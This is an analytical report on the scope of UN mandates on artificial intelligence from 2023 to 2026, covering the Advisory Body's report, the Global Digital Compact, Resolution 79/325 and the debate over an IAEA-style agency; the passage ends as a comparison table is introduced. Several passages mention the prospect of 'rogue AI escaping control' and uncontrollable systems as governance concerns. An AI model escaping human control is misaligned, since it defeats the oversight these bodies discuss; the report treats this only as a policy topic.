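# The scope of United Nations mandates on artificial intelligence, 2023–2026

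## What a United Nations mandate is and how its scope can be compared

Between 2023 and 2025, three main United Nations texts set out what new international bodies on artificial intelligence (AI) should do. The High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), a group of experts convened by the Secretary-General, published its report *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. The same month, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), an agreement among governments on digital technology. In August 2025, the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which contains the terms of reference for two bodies: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue).

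People who want the UN to act on AI have different goals. Some want to reduce catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or harm on a similar scale, through either misuse or loss of human control. Others care most about development, especially the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN members adopted in 2015 for the year 2030. Others want fair rules on data, or protection for human rights. Do the UN's AI mandates combine these goals, and does it matter if they do?

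Whether a mandate connects its tasks can matter in practice. Suppose a body must both help poor countries acquire AI and study how AI might go badly wrong. If nothing in its founding text connects the two tasks, its staff can spend the whole budget on training courses without breaching the mandate. Making the help depend on safety duties would prevent this. There is also a case against tight connections. A government in a poor country could fairly object to a rule that withholds computing power until it meets duties written with the largest AI companies in mind, and scientists may do better work on one subject than on four. A written connection also has little effect if the body has no means of acting on it, so the powers of UN bodies have to be considered first.

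### What a mandate is, and where it stops

A mandate is the set of tasks, subjects and powers that a founding text gives to a body. The United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) uses the word slightly more narrowly, generally to mean "a request or directive for action" by the Secretariat (the UN's permanent staff) or another UN entity, set out in the UN Charter or in a decision of a body made up of governments. The proposals in *Governing AI for Humanity* are not yet mandates under that definition, because an expert group's recommendations require the Secretariat to act only once the General Assembly or the Economic and Social Council, a smaller body of 54 states, adopts them.

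A mandate also limits what a body may do. In the 1990s the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, and the General Assembly put much the same question to the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, about whether the use of nuclear weapons is lawful. The Court declined to answer the WHO. In its *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, it reasoned that international organisations, unlike states, have no general competence, only the powers their member states give them. The WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons whether or not the weapons were legal, but the question of legality was outside its remit. The Court did answer the General Assembly, finding in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) that the question bore on many of the Assembly's concerns under the Charter, including disarmament, the use of force and the development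 of international law. By the same reasoning, a panel whose task is to assess published research on AI could not start inspecting laboratories on its own initiative, however alarming the research.

### Who can create which kind of body

Six kinds of body come up in the debate on AI.

| Kind of body | Who can create it | What it typically does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert advisory group | The Secretary-General | Studies a problem and recommends | The Advisory Body |
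| Scientific panel | The General Assembly | Assesses evidence | The Scientific Panel |
| Forum | The General Assembly | Brings governments and others together to talk | The Global Dialogue |
| Secretariat office | The Secretary-General, with a budget that the Assembly approves | Prepares meetings, drafts reports, coordinates | Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs |
| Specialised agency | Governments, by an agreement among themselves | Sets standards, gives technical help | World Health Organization |
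| Treaty body | The states that join a treaty | Monitors those states, sometimes by inspection | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |

An advisory group is the quickest to set up because no government has to vote on it, but its members speak only for themselves. According to the United Nations, the Secretary-General convened the Advisory Body for 12 months from 26 October 2023, with 39 members from 33 countries who served in a personal capacity, and the group delivered an interim report in under two months.

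The legal basis for panels and forums is Article 22 of the United Nations Charter, which allows the General Assembly to set up the subsidiary organs it thinks necessary for its functions. The Assembly cannot delegate powers it lacks, so these organs cannot give governments orders that the Assembly could not give itself. Offices inside the Secretariat also depend on the Assembly, because the Secretary-General appoints their staff under the Assembly's regulations and with the Assembly's money.

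Specialised agencies and treaty bodies take far more work to create. Under Article 59, the UN can start negotiations for a new agency, but only governments can conclude them. The Economic and Social Council then makes an agreement with the agency, which the Assembly must approve. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and states can take years to do so. In return, governments can get a body with stronger powers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has inspected more than 5,000 industrial facilities, by the United Nations' count. A body created by the Assembly or the Secretary-General alone would need each host government's consent to do that.

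### What a General Assembly resolution binds

The General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter. The United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly* describes what it sends to governments as recommendations. Only the Security Council, the 15-member body with primary responsibility for peace, can make decisions that all UN members have agreed in advance to carry out. Most Assembly resolutions pass without a vote, after informal negotiation. This consensus gives a resolution more political weight but does not make it legally binding.

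The Assembly has more authority inside the organisation. It can give tasks to the Secretary-General, who must perform them under Article 98. It also sets the budget and divides the cost among the members. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice advised by nine votes to five that the costs of UN operations in the Congo and the Middle East were "expenses of the Organization", which members must pay in the shares the Assembly fixes. According to the UN record of the debate on that opinion, one delegate remarked that the provision on expenses was one of the few in the Charter that let a majority bind every member. A state whose arrears reach two full years of contributions can lose its vote.

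The Assembly can oblige a government to help pay for a panel on AI, but not to answer its questions. It has even less power over AI companies, which are not members of the UN. A resolution can reach them only through governments or by invitation.

The opening verb of each paragraph in a UN resolution is a good guide to the paragraph's force. In Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly "establishes" the Scientific Panel and "decides" when the Global Dialogue will meet. It "requests" staff support from the Secretary-General, which in UN usage amounts to an instruction, but only "encourages" states, companies and foundations to contribute.

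### Money and time as limits

A mandate's budget limits its scope, as does its wording. Resolution 79/325 requires the Secretary-General to find staff support for the two AI bodies "within existing resources and mandates". For further help, the Assembly looks to voluntary contributions, which donors must make public. In 2024, more than 15 per cent of Assembly resolutions ordered new activities within existing resources. The United Nations found such resolutions over four times as prevalent as in 2000, and its officials called the practice unsustainable.

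Voluntary funding can also separate goals that a mandate joins. About 80 per cent of the UN system's funds in 2023 came from voluntary contributions (for the Secretariat alone, about 40 per cent), and donors earmarked over 85 per cent of the system's voluntary funding for purposes they chose. A founding text may give a body equal duties on safety and on capacity-building, meaning help with skills, computing power, data and institutions, mainly for developing countries. If donors pay only for capacity-building, that is the body's remit in practice.

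Mandates can also be compared by how long they last. The Advisory Body had a year, but more than 85 per cent of active UN mandates lack any instruction on review or termination. The UN General Assembly tried to change this in March 2026 with Resolution 80/251, *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026). Governments agreed to put review clauses in all new and renewed mandates and to consider review cycles of three to five years. They also reaffirmed that a mandate stays valid until the UN has fully implemented it or it expires on its own terms, unless member states decide otherwise.

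Resolution 79/325 predates these rules. It sets three-year terms for the Scientific Panel's members. The Assembly "may" decide whether to continue both bodies' terms of reference when it reviews the Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. That is closer to a review date than to an expiry date. Even so, scientists who know that governments will soon discuss their future have a reason to be careful with those governments, and would be unwise to plan ten years of work.

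### Five questions for every text

The same five questions can be put to each of the AI texts.

1. Which subjects does the remit cover? The answer is usually a list, and a list can be long without ranking anything on it.
2. Which tasks does the body have? To assess research, to host a discussion, to train officials and to verify what a company has done are very different jobs, even where the subject is identical.
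3. Which powers come with the tasks? A body might be able to demand information, set binding standards, inspect, or impose a penalty. It might also have none of these and depend on persuasion.
4. Which exclusions apply? Some are explicit. The Compact and Resolution 79/325 concern only the non-military domain, which leaves out military AI, and in the resolution this limit stands in the preamble, where a hurried reader could miss it. Other exclusions are plain silences, and these are harder to interpret, since negotiators may have rejected a subject or never thought of it.
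5. For how long does the remit run, and on what money?

The first question concerns breadth and the third concerns strength, and the two are easily confused. The Global Dialogue has a broad remit, from safe systems and human rights to open-source software, but each annual meeting ends in a summary by its two chairs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons deals with only one class of weapon, but it sends inspectors. A government that wants to look active on AI without accepting any new duty will tend to prefer a broad mandate to a strong one. The length of a text is not evidence of strength either, since the average Assembly resolution has grown by 55 per cent since 2020 while the regular budget has largely stagnated.

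### Three ways to link two goals

Two goals in one text can stand in three relations, and the Charter happens to contain a case of each.

The weakest link between two goals is listing them together, where a text names both and makes neither depend on the other. Article 1 of the Charter lists peace and human rights in this way, as separate purposes of the organisation. An invented example for AI would be: "The body shall consider the prevention of large-scale AI accidents and the use of AI in rural clinics." Either half would still make sense without the other.

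Goals are linked by purpose when the drafters present one as a means to the other. Under Article 55, the UN promotes higher living standards "with a view to" the stability that peaceful relations need. A hypothetical AI mandate could read, "The body shall study large-scale AI accidents in order that rural clinics can adopt AI safely." It matters which goal serves the other, because safety research meant to help clinics will probably concentrate on accidents that happen in clinics, which may not be the ones that could kill millions.

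The strongest relation between two goals is a condition, which makes a benefit under one depend on a duty under the other. Article 19 of the UN Charter makes a member's vote depend on its payments. A condition for AI might read: "A country shall receive shared computing power only if it reports serious AI accidents within three days." A country that failed to report would lose the computing power, provided that somebody checked the reports and controlled the computers.

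That proviso distinguishes the strength of a link from the strength of a body. For example, an unenforceable condition in a resolution may have less effect than a purpose clause in the founding treaty of a well-funded agency.

### The texts and bodies by date

- 26 October 2023: The Secretary-General convenes the Advisory Body.
- 21 March 2024: The General Assembly adopts Resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development.
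- 1 July 2024: The Assembly adopts Resolution 78/311, on capacity-building in AI.
- September 2024: The Advisory Body publishes *Governing AI for Humanity*.
- 22 September 2024: The Assembly adopts the Pact for the Future (Resolution 79/1), with the Compact as an annex.
- 26 August 2025: The UN General Assembly adopts Resolution 79/325 without a vote.
- 25 September 2025: Governments formally launch the Global Dialogue; a call for candidates for the Scientific Panel runs until 31 October, as IISD (2025), a research institute for sustainable development, reported.
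- 31 March 2026: The Assembly adopts Resolution 80/251, on mandates in general.
- July 2026: The first Global Dialogue meets in Geneva.
- 2027: The second Global Dialogue is due in New York, and the Assembly session that will review the Compact opens in September.

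## The Advisory Body's principles and seven recommendations, 2023–2024

The Secretary-General's terms of reference for the Advisory Body, annexed to its *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), required it to produce analysis and recommendations on "the international governance of artificial intelligence", without singling out safety or development. They do not mention the SDGs, human rights, data or catastrophic risk. The closest they come to listing subjects is a line on membership, which calls for a balance of expertise related to the "risks and applications" of AI.

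The other clauses required the Advisory Body to deliver a first report by 31 December 2023 and a second by 31 August 2024, and allowed the second to contain detailed recommendations for a new international agency. The Advisory Body could only consult people and publish. It also had to "fully respect" UN structures and national, regional and industry "prerogatives", even though it was advising on how to govern that industry. Donors paid for the work, and the Advisory Body thanked 14, including the European Union, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China.

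Because the remit was so open, the 39 members could choose their own goals, and they chose development early. In December 2023, they called AI's contribution to the SDGs "a key measure of our success" (*UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, 2023). They set no such measure for safety. One of their five working groups dealt with risks and challenges, and another with opportunities. All the groups shared ten themes, which included gender and open-source software but not safety.

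### Five principles and seven functions

In the interim report, the Advisory Body proposed five principles for any new international institution on AI.

1. Governance should be inclusive, "by and for the benefit of all".
2. Governance must serve the public interest. The members wrote that self-regulation by companies is not enough and that states need to enforce binding norms.
3. Governance of AI should develop "in step with data governance" and with data commons, which are shared pools of data on matters such as public health and climate change.
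4. Governance must be universal, work through a network of institutions, and involve companies, academics and civil society alongside governments.
5. Governance should rest on the UN Charter, international human rights law and other agreed commitments, such as the SDGs.

No principle mentions safety or catastrophe. A reader could infer both from the public-interest principle, since the members' explanation of it includes "do no harm". But they added that avoiding harm is "necessary, but not sufficient", and they wanted governments to count missed uses too, meaning benefits that people lose through excessive caution. The fifth principle lists human rights and the SDGs together without explaining what to do when they conflict, for example when a health ministry could improve a diagnostic model by using patients' records without their consent. The third principle goes a little further by tying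 the rules on AI to the rules on the data that AI systems depend on.

The fifth principle drew the strongest support in the consultations that followed. Two civil-society organisations, GPD and ECNL (2024), complained that the Advisory Body had not applied it itself. The interim report lists existing institutions as possible models, including those for nuclear weapons and finance, but does not evaluate how well they work or how they would perform on human rights. The final report discusses such models at greater length but still does not assess their human rights record.

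The Advisory Body also listed seven functions, because principles alone do not define an institution's work. It ordered the functions by "hardness", which is roughly how much authority over governments each one needs, then divided them into 15 smaller tasks and estimated how long each would take to set up.

| Function | Estimated time to set up |
|---|---|
| 1. Assess where AI is heading and what follows from it | 6–12 months |
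| 2. Make national and regional rules compatible and ground them in international norms | 6–24 months |
| 3. Harmonise standards, safety and risk-management frameworks | 12–24 months |
| 4. Help people develop and use AI for economic and social benefit | 12–24 months |
| 5. Share talent, computing power and data for the SDGs | 12–24 months |
| 6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response | 36 months |
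| 7. Secure compliance with agreed norms | 24–36 months |

The list is ordered by difficulty, not urgency, so catastrophic risk appears at both ends. The first task is to look ahead for dangers, which includes sorting AI models on a scale from no risk to "untenable", and the last is to act on those dangers. The tasks that would take three years include creating an emergency capacity with "off-switches" and checking that AI systems comply with international law. Sharing AI for the SDGs would take two years at most.

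In consultations in early 2024, some participants told the Advisory Body that the harder functions, such as verification and enforcement, would first need treaty obligations, and that the case for giving them to an institution "was not yet made". Others asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". The members took the more cautious view. Their seven recommendations of September 2024 draw mainly on the first five functions and keep little of the sixth beyond a voluntary exchange of information about incidents.

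### Evidence on exclusion and on risk

The Advisory Body's main argument for acting through the UN was that most countries had no part in existing efforts. It took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted which countries had joined each one:

- the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (2019);
- the AI principles of the Group of 20 (2019);
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024);
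- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022);
- a ministers' statement of the Group of Seven (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit (2023);
- the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit (2024).

Seven countries had joined all seven initiatives and 118 had joined none. Forty-eight of the 118 belong to the UN's African Group and 44 to its Asia and the Pacific Group. None belongs to the Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States.

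The figure of seven is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample includes a statement by the Group of Seven. Only that group's members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) could therefore have joined every initiative in the sample. The figure of 118 does not depend on including that statement, although it would be lower if the sample had included regional initiatives such as those of the African Union.

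Exclusion is first of all a matter of fairness, but the Advisory Body also connected it to safety, arguing that governance has to span the globe to avert "races to the bottom" on safety and rights. It added in a footnote that any future red lines for AI, comparable to the ban on human cloning, would be enforceable only with global support and monitoring. In this argument, inclusion is a means to safety. A sceptic could reply that few countries host the companies that build the most advanced systems, so an agreement among those few might achieve more, and sooner. The same footnote contains support for both positions, because the cost of the most advanced systems is rising, which keeps their builders few, while the cost of any given system is falling, which lets it spread.

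The Advisory Body commissioned a survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, to gather evidence on risk. The office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy ran it from 13 to 25 May 2024, and 348 experts from 68 countries replied. The sample was not random, because the office invited people from its own networks and the Advisory Body's, then others whom early respondents suggested. Respondents were almost evenly split between nationals of countries in the Western European and Others Group (175) and those from elsewhere (173). Of the 348, 127 reported technical expertise in training or developing AI.

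The experts rated, on a five-point scale, how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. For AI harms as a whole, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned. They then rated 14 areas of harm separately, and the table lists the six that worried them most and the two that worried them least.

| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
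|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from control and ownership of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of human control | 42% |
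| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

Loss of control ranked second from last, but this does not show that the experts thought it unimportant. The question was whether harms would grow in the 18 months to November 2025, not how severe they could become. An expert who saw a small chance of millions of deaths in 2035 could honestly have ticked "not concerned". Catastrophic misuse has no item of its own. The item on malicious use by non-state actors gives crime and terrorism as examples, so it covers both phone scams and engineered pandemics.

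Experts from outside the Western European and Others Group gave unintended autonomous actions an average of 3.28 out of 5, against 2.95 for experts from within it. This difference does not fit the idea that loss of control is a worry of rich countries. Only one of the 14 areas, inaccurate information from AI in critical fields such as medicine, showed a larger difference between the two groups.

About 120 experts replied to a second survey, in August 2024, which covered only the benefits of AI. Of those who answered the questions on the SDGs, 46 per cent thought it likely that AI would have a major positive effect within three years in high- and upper-middle-income countries. For poorer countries the figure was 21 per cent, and the experts rated weak infrastructure and lack of computing power as the most important barriers there. Neither survey included a question about trading benefits against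 risks, so the Advisory Body had no data on how much of one the experts would give up for the other.

### The seven recommendations

None of the seven proposed bodies and processes could demand information, issue binding rules, carry out inspections or impose penalties. Governments later took up some of them and dropped others. The seven differ in their tasks and stated goals. The table below covers only the wording of each recommendation, not the accompanying text.

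| Recommendation | Development or SDGs | Human rights | Data | Risk or safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 2. Policy dialogue | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. Standards exchange | No | No | No | No |
| 4. Capacity development network | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. Global fund | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Data framework | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7. AI office | No | No | No | No |

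No recommendation names all four goals, and none mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control.

The scientific panel would start with 30 to 50 volunteer experts and run for an initial three to five years. Its members would write an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, a quarterly digest on areas where AI could help achieve the SDGs, and ad hoc reports on emerging issues, in particular new risks and gaps in governance. They would assess research but not necessarily do their own.

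This timetable favours development. In an ordinary year the panel would publish four digests on the SDGs and no separate report on risk, unless its members decided that a new issue had emerged. Near the end of the report, the Advisory Body suggested that the panel could also use the digests to commission research on the prospect of uncontrollable AI, but the recommendation itself limits them to the SDGs.

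Readers can also easily keep the half of the panel's remit they prefer and drop the other, because the text only lists the two together. The Advisory Body's press release, *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), mentions the ad hoc reports on risk but leaves out the SDG digests. *The UN unveils plan for AI* (2024), from GZERO Media, whose founder was one of the Advisory Body's rapporteurs, mentions the digests but leaves out the risk reports.

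The US government doubted that such a panel could work. In its feedback on the interim report, it argued that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change succeeded because scientists already agreed on much of the evidence, whereas a panel on AI would reflect "the particular intuitions of the selected experts". The final recommendation partly meets this objection, since the panel would report both where scientists agree and where they need more research. The recommendation is weaker on access to information. In the interim report, the Advisory Body had wanted arrangements with companies to open up information for research, but the panel's final list of tasks includes none, so the panel would depend on what companies chose to share.

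**Policy dialogue.** Governments and other participants would meet twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings, to work towards compatible rules, discuss the panel's reports and share practices that "foster development while furthering respect, protection and fulfilment of all human rights". This wording ties development to rights, so a practice that brought growth at the expense of rights would not fit it. The text links opportunities and risks more loosely, with "pursuing opportunities as well as managing risks". The Advisory Body suggested that one yearly meeting could concentrate on opportunities and the other on risks.

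The dialogue's most concrete safety task is the voluntary sharing of serious incidents, defined as those that "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". The Advisory Body took the idea from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), where states reassure each other about nuclear safety, and from the WHO's disease surveillance. Under this definition, an incident in which a company lost control of an AI system but contained the problem by itself would not count, even if other companies could learn from it. Because sharing is voluntary, a government could also withhold an incident it found embarrassing.

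**Standards exchange.** Technical standards define terms and set out how to build or measure something. The main international standards organisations had 117 standards on AI by June 2024, up from 3 in 2018, but terms such as "fairness" and "safety" still had no agreed definition. The exchange would bring these organisations together with companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel to keep a register of definitions and standards, debate them and identify gaps. The UN would write no standards of its own. The recommendation names no wider goal, but the exchange could serve several, because nobody can check whether a duty to be "safe" has been met until people agree what the word means. The Advisory Body noted that formal safety standards could one day become a basis for monitoring and verification.

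**Capacity development network.** The network would connect training centres affiliated with the UN, ideally one or two in each region. The centres would train public officials, run online courses and fellowships, and give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to data and computing power. They would also offer sandboxes, which are controlled settings for trying out AI systems. The need is plain from one figure: of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters, none was in a developing country. (The Advisory Body admitted that this is a rough measure, since most such clusters lack the chips that advanced AI requires.)

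The Advisory Body mentioned safety only in the explanation, where it wrote that risk assessments and safety testing "would have to be built into" the training. This is a sensible design, because people would learn to test systems while they learned to make them. But the text does not make a centre's computing time conditional on doing the testing.

**Global fund.** The Advisory Body estimated that closing the worst gaps in AI capacity would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which covers all 17 goals, raised $57.7 million in 2023. The new fund would therefore have needed between 6 and 17 times as much, with much of it coming from companies, which had given the Joint SDG Fund a total of $83,155 since 2017.

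The fund would pay for shared computing resources, data sets and AI models, as well as tools to test models and safety solutions that any country could use. All of this spending has one stated aim, "local empowerment for the SDGs", so the safety work would serve development, which affects what kind of safety work the fund would support. The Advisory Body described small and medium-sized models as a possible investment, for instance to train farmers in their own language. Tests designed for those models would be useful, but they would show little about whether the most advanced systems could escape human control.

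The fund could also have set conditions on its grants. The Advisory Body hoped the fund would give countries with different rules "incentives to develop common templates" for governing data and models, but did not make any grant depend on adopting them.

**Data framework.** A UN agency such as the Commission on International Trade Law would start a process to agree definitions and principles for AI training data. The process would also produce common standards on where the data come from and how developers use them. The purpose of these standards would be "transparent and rights-based accountability", which links the framework to human rights. The framework would also include marketplaces for anonymised data, model contracts and data trusts, in which trustees control access to pooled data on terms set by the data's owners.

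The framework would not create new rights or prescribe how existing rights apply internationally, and its results "need not be binding law". The recommendation does not mention catastrophic risk, and nothing in it would lead governments to discuss, for example, whether developers should keep some kinds of data on dangerous pathogens out of training sets.

**AI office.** A small office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, would support the other six proposals, keep in touch with companies, academics and civil society, and advise the Secretary-General. Its possible tasks for the first year include classifying risks and supporting the dialogue, with risk thresholds and safety frameworks in different jurisdictions as "an initial priority topic". A risk threshold is a level of danger beyond which a developer or government has to act, so safety might have come early on the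 dialogue's agenda. However, this topic appears only in a box of suggestions, outside the office's mandate.

The office would concentrate on civilian uses of AI, which leaves out states' use of AI in armed conflict, the harm that ranked second in the Advisory Body's survey. Elsewhere in the report, the members urged governments to follow up calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but they did not assign any of the seven bodies to pursue it.

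### The weight of catastrophic risk beside other harms

The members wrote about catastrophe more directly in the interim report of December 2023 than in the final one. They noted concern that uncontrollable AI could pose "an existential threat to humanity", but added that people disagree over whether and how to assess such threats. They warned that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and that "the possibility of rogue AI escaping control" could not be ruled out. They therefore wrote that "capabilities must be created at a global level" to monitor, report and respond quickly.

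The final report does not repeat the phrases "existential threat" or "rogue AI". Its passages relevant to catastrophic risk fall into four kinds.

- On present control, the Advisory Body wrote that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to control its outputs fully. It used this as an argument for global governance in general.
- On misuse, it wanted states to keep powerful and potentially autonomous systems away from criminals and terrorists. It also listed AI's interaction with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems among the risks to individuals.
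- On extinction, it reported meeting people who feared "darker futures", including the end of humanity. It replied that it did not know what the future would bring and had focused on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science".
- On what might come later, it proposed in a footnote that the dialogue could debate a ban on developing "uncontainable or uncontrollable AI systems". It also named signs that could justify stronger institutions, among them the prospect of such systems and indications of superintelligence.

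This is little for a 100-page report, and almost all of it is outside the recommendations. By comparison, a full-page box covers children, and a three-page box with charts covers AI's contribution to the SDGs. In the report's risk categories, the nuclear and biological item comes last in a bracketed list that also includes loneliness and self-driving cars. Loss of control over AI systems is not one of the categories.

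One reason is how the Advisory Body classified risks. It grouped them by who is vulnerable, so that governments would think about "who" is at risk as well as "what" the risk is. This works well for discrimination or harm to children, where some people suffer more than others. It is less useful for a disaster that could kill people everywhere, although countries with weak hospitals would probably suffer the most in a pandemic. The need for agreement may also have contributed, since the text represents what the members called a "majority consensus" and experts disagree sharply about extinction.

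The near-term focus is hard to reconcile with the Advisory Body's warning that, because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, governments that wait until a threat is visible may act too late. Its remedy was a "watching brief", in which experts watch for emerging risks and governments keep talking. That would help if warning signs appeared well before the danger and governments could then act quickly, but the Advisory Body had estimated that setting up an emergency response would take three years.

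The panel's remit and most of the dialogue's treat risk and development as parallel concerns, while the fund treats safety as a means to development. The Advisory Body's general argument for governance was similar. It feared that countries would miss AI's benefits through "lack of trust" and weak governance, so good rules would help the technology spread.

Nuclear energy is the report's only full example of making benefits conditional on safeguards. Under the IAEA's arrangement, states that accept safeguards against weapons receive technical help with peaceful uses. The Advisory Body described this bargain with approval and drew from it the lesson that countries need inclusive access to a technology's benefits. It then presented its own network and fund as the response, though these include the help without the safeguards. The report raises a condition for AI only once, as a distant possibility,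 when discussing an international AI agency that the members decided not to recommend. There, the Advisory Body suggested that a future mechanism to enforce red lines might include shared research and benefits "as part of the bargain".

This choice is defensible because the countries that would use the network and the fund are mostly not the ones where companies build the most advanced systems, so a condition on shared computing power would not have affected the largest developers. A bargain like the nuclear one can reduce catastrophic risk only if the parties that pose the risk want something the UN can give or withhold, and the report does not identify what that would be.

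### Would the dialogue govern "all aspects of AI"?

The Advisory Body wrote that its policy dialogue "does not mean global governance of all aspects of AI", which it called "impossible and undesirable" because states' interests and priorities diverge.

This is hard to accept as a statement about subjects, because it seems a delegate could raise almost any aspect of AI. The same members called for a global approach that cuts across political, economic, social, ethical, human rights, technical, environmental "and other domains". Their suggested agenda for the dialogue includes the SDGs, the protection of children, climate, risk management and technical standards. Workshops could cover limits on open-source releases of the most advanced AI, and competition law, which the Advisory Body elsewhere left to national and regional authorities. Even military AI is not ruled out, since a footnote lists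 the UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs among the bodies that could contribute.

The Advisory Body's reassurance is accurate about power, since participants would exchange views and publish nothing binding. But the proposed remit is very broad as well as very weak, and the reassurance does not address its breadth.

The statement also leaves open which aspects do need global governance. If states disagree too much to govern everything together, they could select the few dangers that threaten all of them. Uncontrollable AI is an obvious candidate because rival governments would all lose from it, and the Advisory Body's footnote on red lines supports this choice. But the Advisory Body did not make that selection. Under its proposal, a ban on uncontrollable systems would be one of many possible topics at a twice-yearly dialogue, and one of the two meetings might be mainly about opportunities.

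## Why the Advisory Body did not recommend a single AI agency

In 2023, several influential people called for a new international agency for AI, and some, including the Secretary-General, named the IAEA as a model. The Advisory Body's terms of reference allowed it to propose such an agency in detail, but its members decided not to recommend one, at least for the time being.

### The calls for an agency in 2023

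One of the most detailed proposals was *Governance of superintelligence*, a post published on 22 May 2023 by three leaders of the AI company OpenAI. It dealt with future AI systems that would far exceed human abilities. The three expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" for any project above a set level of capability or computing power. This authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system. Smaller projects would not need licences or audits.

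OpenAI's leaders wanted this authority to focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and to leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. They also proposed starting gradually, with companies voluntarily adopting parts of the regime before individual countries put it into practice.

Three weeks later, at a press briefing on 12 June 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA, which he admired as a "knowledge-based institution" with some limited regulatory functions (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). He said that only member states could create such an agency, and cautioned that the field moves so fast that norms set today would probably be outdated tomorrow.

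In July, the Security Council held its first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity. The three possible models he mentioned were the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research. An entity modelled on the IAEA might send inspectors, while one modelled on the IPCC would write reports. Guterres gave the entity three goals without ranking them: helping countries to benefit from AI, reducing its risks, and running whatever monitoring and governance they agreed on.

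Not every proposal was for a regulator. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* notes that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wanted a body like CERN, the European physics laboratory where governments pool money and equipment for research.

### Which parts of the IAEA the callers wanted

The IAEA, founded in 1957, does three main kinds of work. It writes safety standards, for instance on protecting people from radiation. It sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It also gives technical help, such as training and equipment for treating cancer or improving crops.

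OpenAI's leaders wanted the standards and the inspections, but their post contains no plan to give other countries training, computing power or any other help. The authority they proposed would also have had a power the IAEA lacks, because it could have restricted the deployment of an unsafe system. The IAEA cannot close a badly run reactor, since its inspections are about weapons and its safety standards are mostly advisory.

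Speaking to the Security Council, Guterres mentioned monitoring but not inspections, and gave more weight to expertise and help. He said a new entity would put its knowledge "at the disposal of the international community" and could support joint research on AI for sustainable development.

The two calls shared a model but would have led to different mandates. OpenAI's agency would have had a single goal, preventing catastrophe. The agency Guterres described would have combined safety with development, though he did not make either depend on the other.

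### The reasons that the members gave

World Politics Review described the Advisory Body as a panel convened to propose the features of a possible UN agency. The final report disappointed anyone who expected that. The Advisory Body explained its decision partly in the passage that introduces the AI office and partly in part 4.E, "Reflections on institutional models", which has a subsection headed "An international AI agency?". Its stated reasons were these:

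1. Nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement.
2. Member states had not shown "much appetite" for an expensive new organisation.
3. The UN system has shortcomings.
4. The members wanted to propose what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.
5. Building international institutions on a larger scale is difficult in practice.

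Four of the five reasons concern whether the world could get an agency. Only the first, which is also the least developed, concerns whether the world needs one. The members wrote that the first point "became clear" in their consultations, but they did not set out the arguments for an agency and explain where each one failed. They also did not estimate what an agency would cost.

The third reason could support or weaken the case for a single agency. If the UN is slow and badly coordinated, governments might do better either to give a small AI office modest work or to set up an independent agency by treaty, with its own staff and budget.

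The members provisionally decided against a single agency before they held their expert discussions or their survey on risk. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) reports that the Advisory Body presented its proposals to member states on 25 March 2024 and conceded that an entity modelled on the IAEA, the main alternative, would be premature. Its expert discussions on particular subjects began four days later, and the survey took place in May. That evidence could still have led the members to confirm or reverse their decision.

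That May, Carme Artigas, one of the two co-chairs and a former Spanish secretary of state for AI, was already proposing a small coordination office. "I don't think there is room for an agency", she said in an interview in Notícias ao Minuto's *UN advisory board report on AI due by mid-July*.

### What an agency might have done

The members did not recommend an agency, but they listed six functions one could have. The table compares these functions with the nearest equivalents among their seven recommendations.

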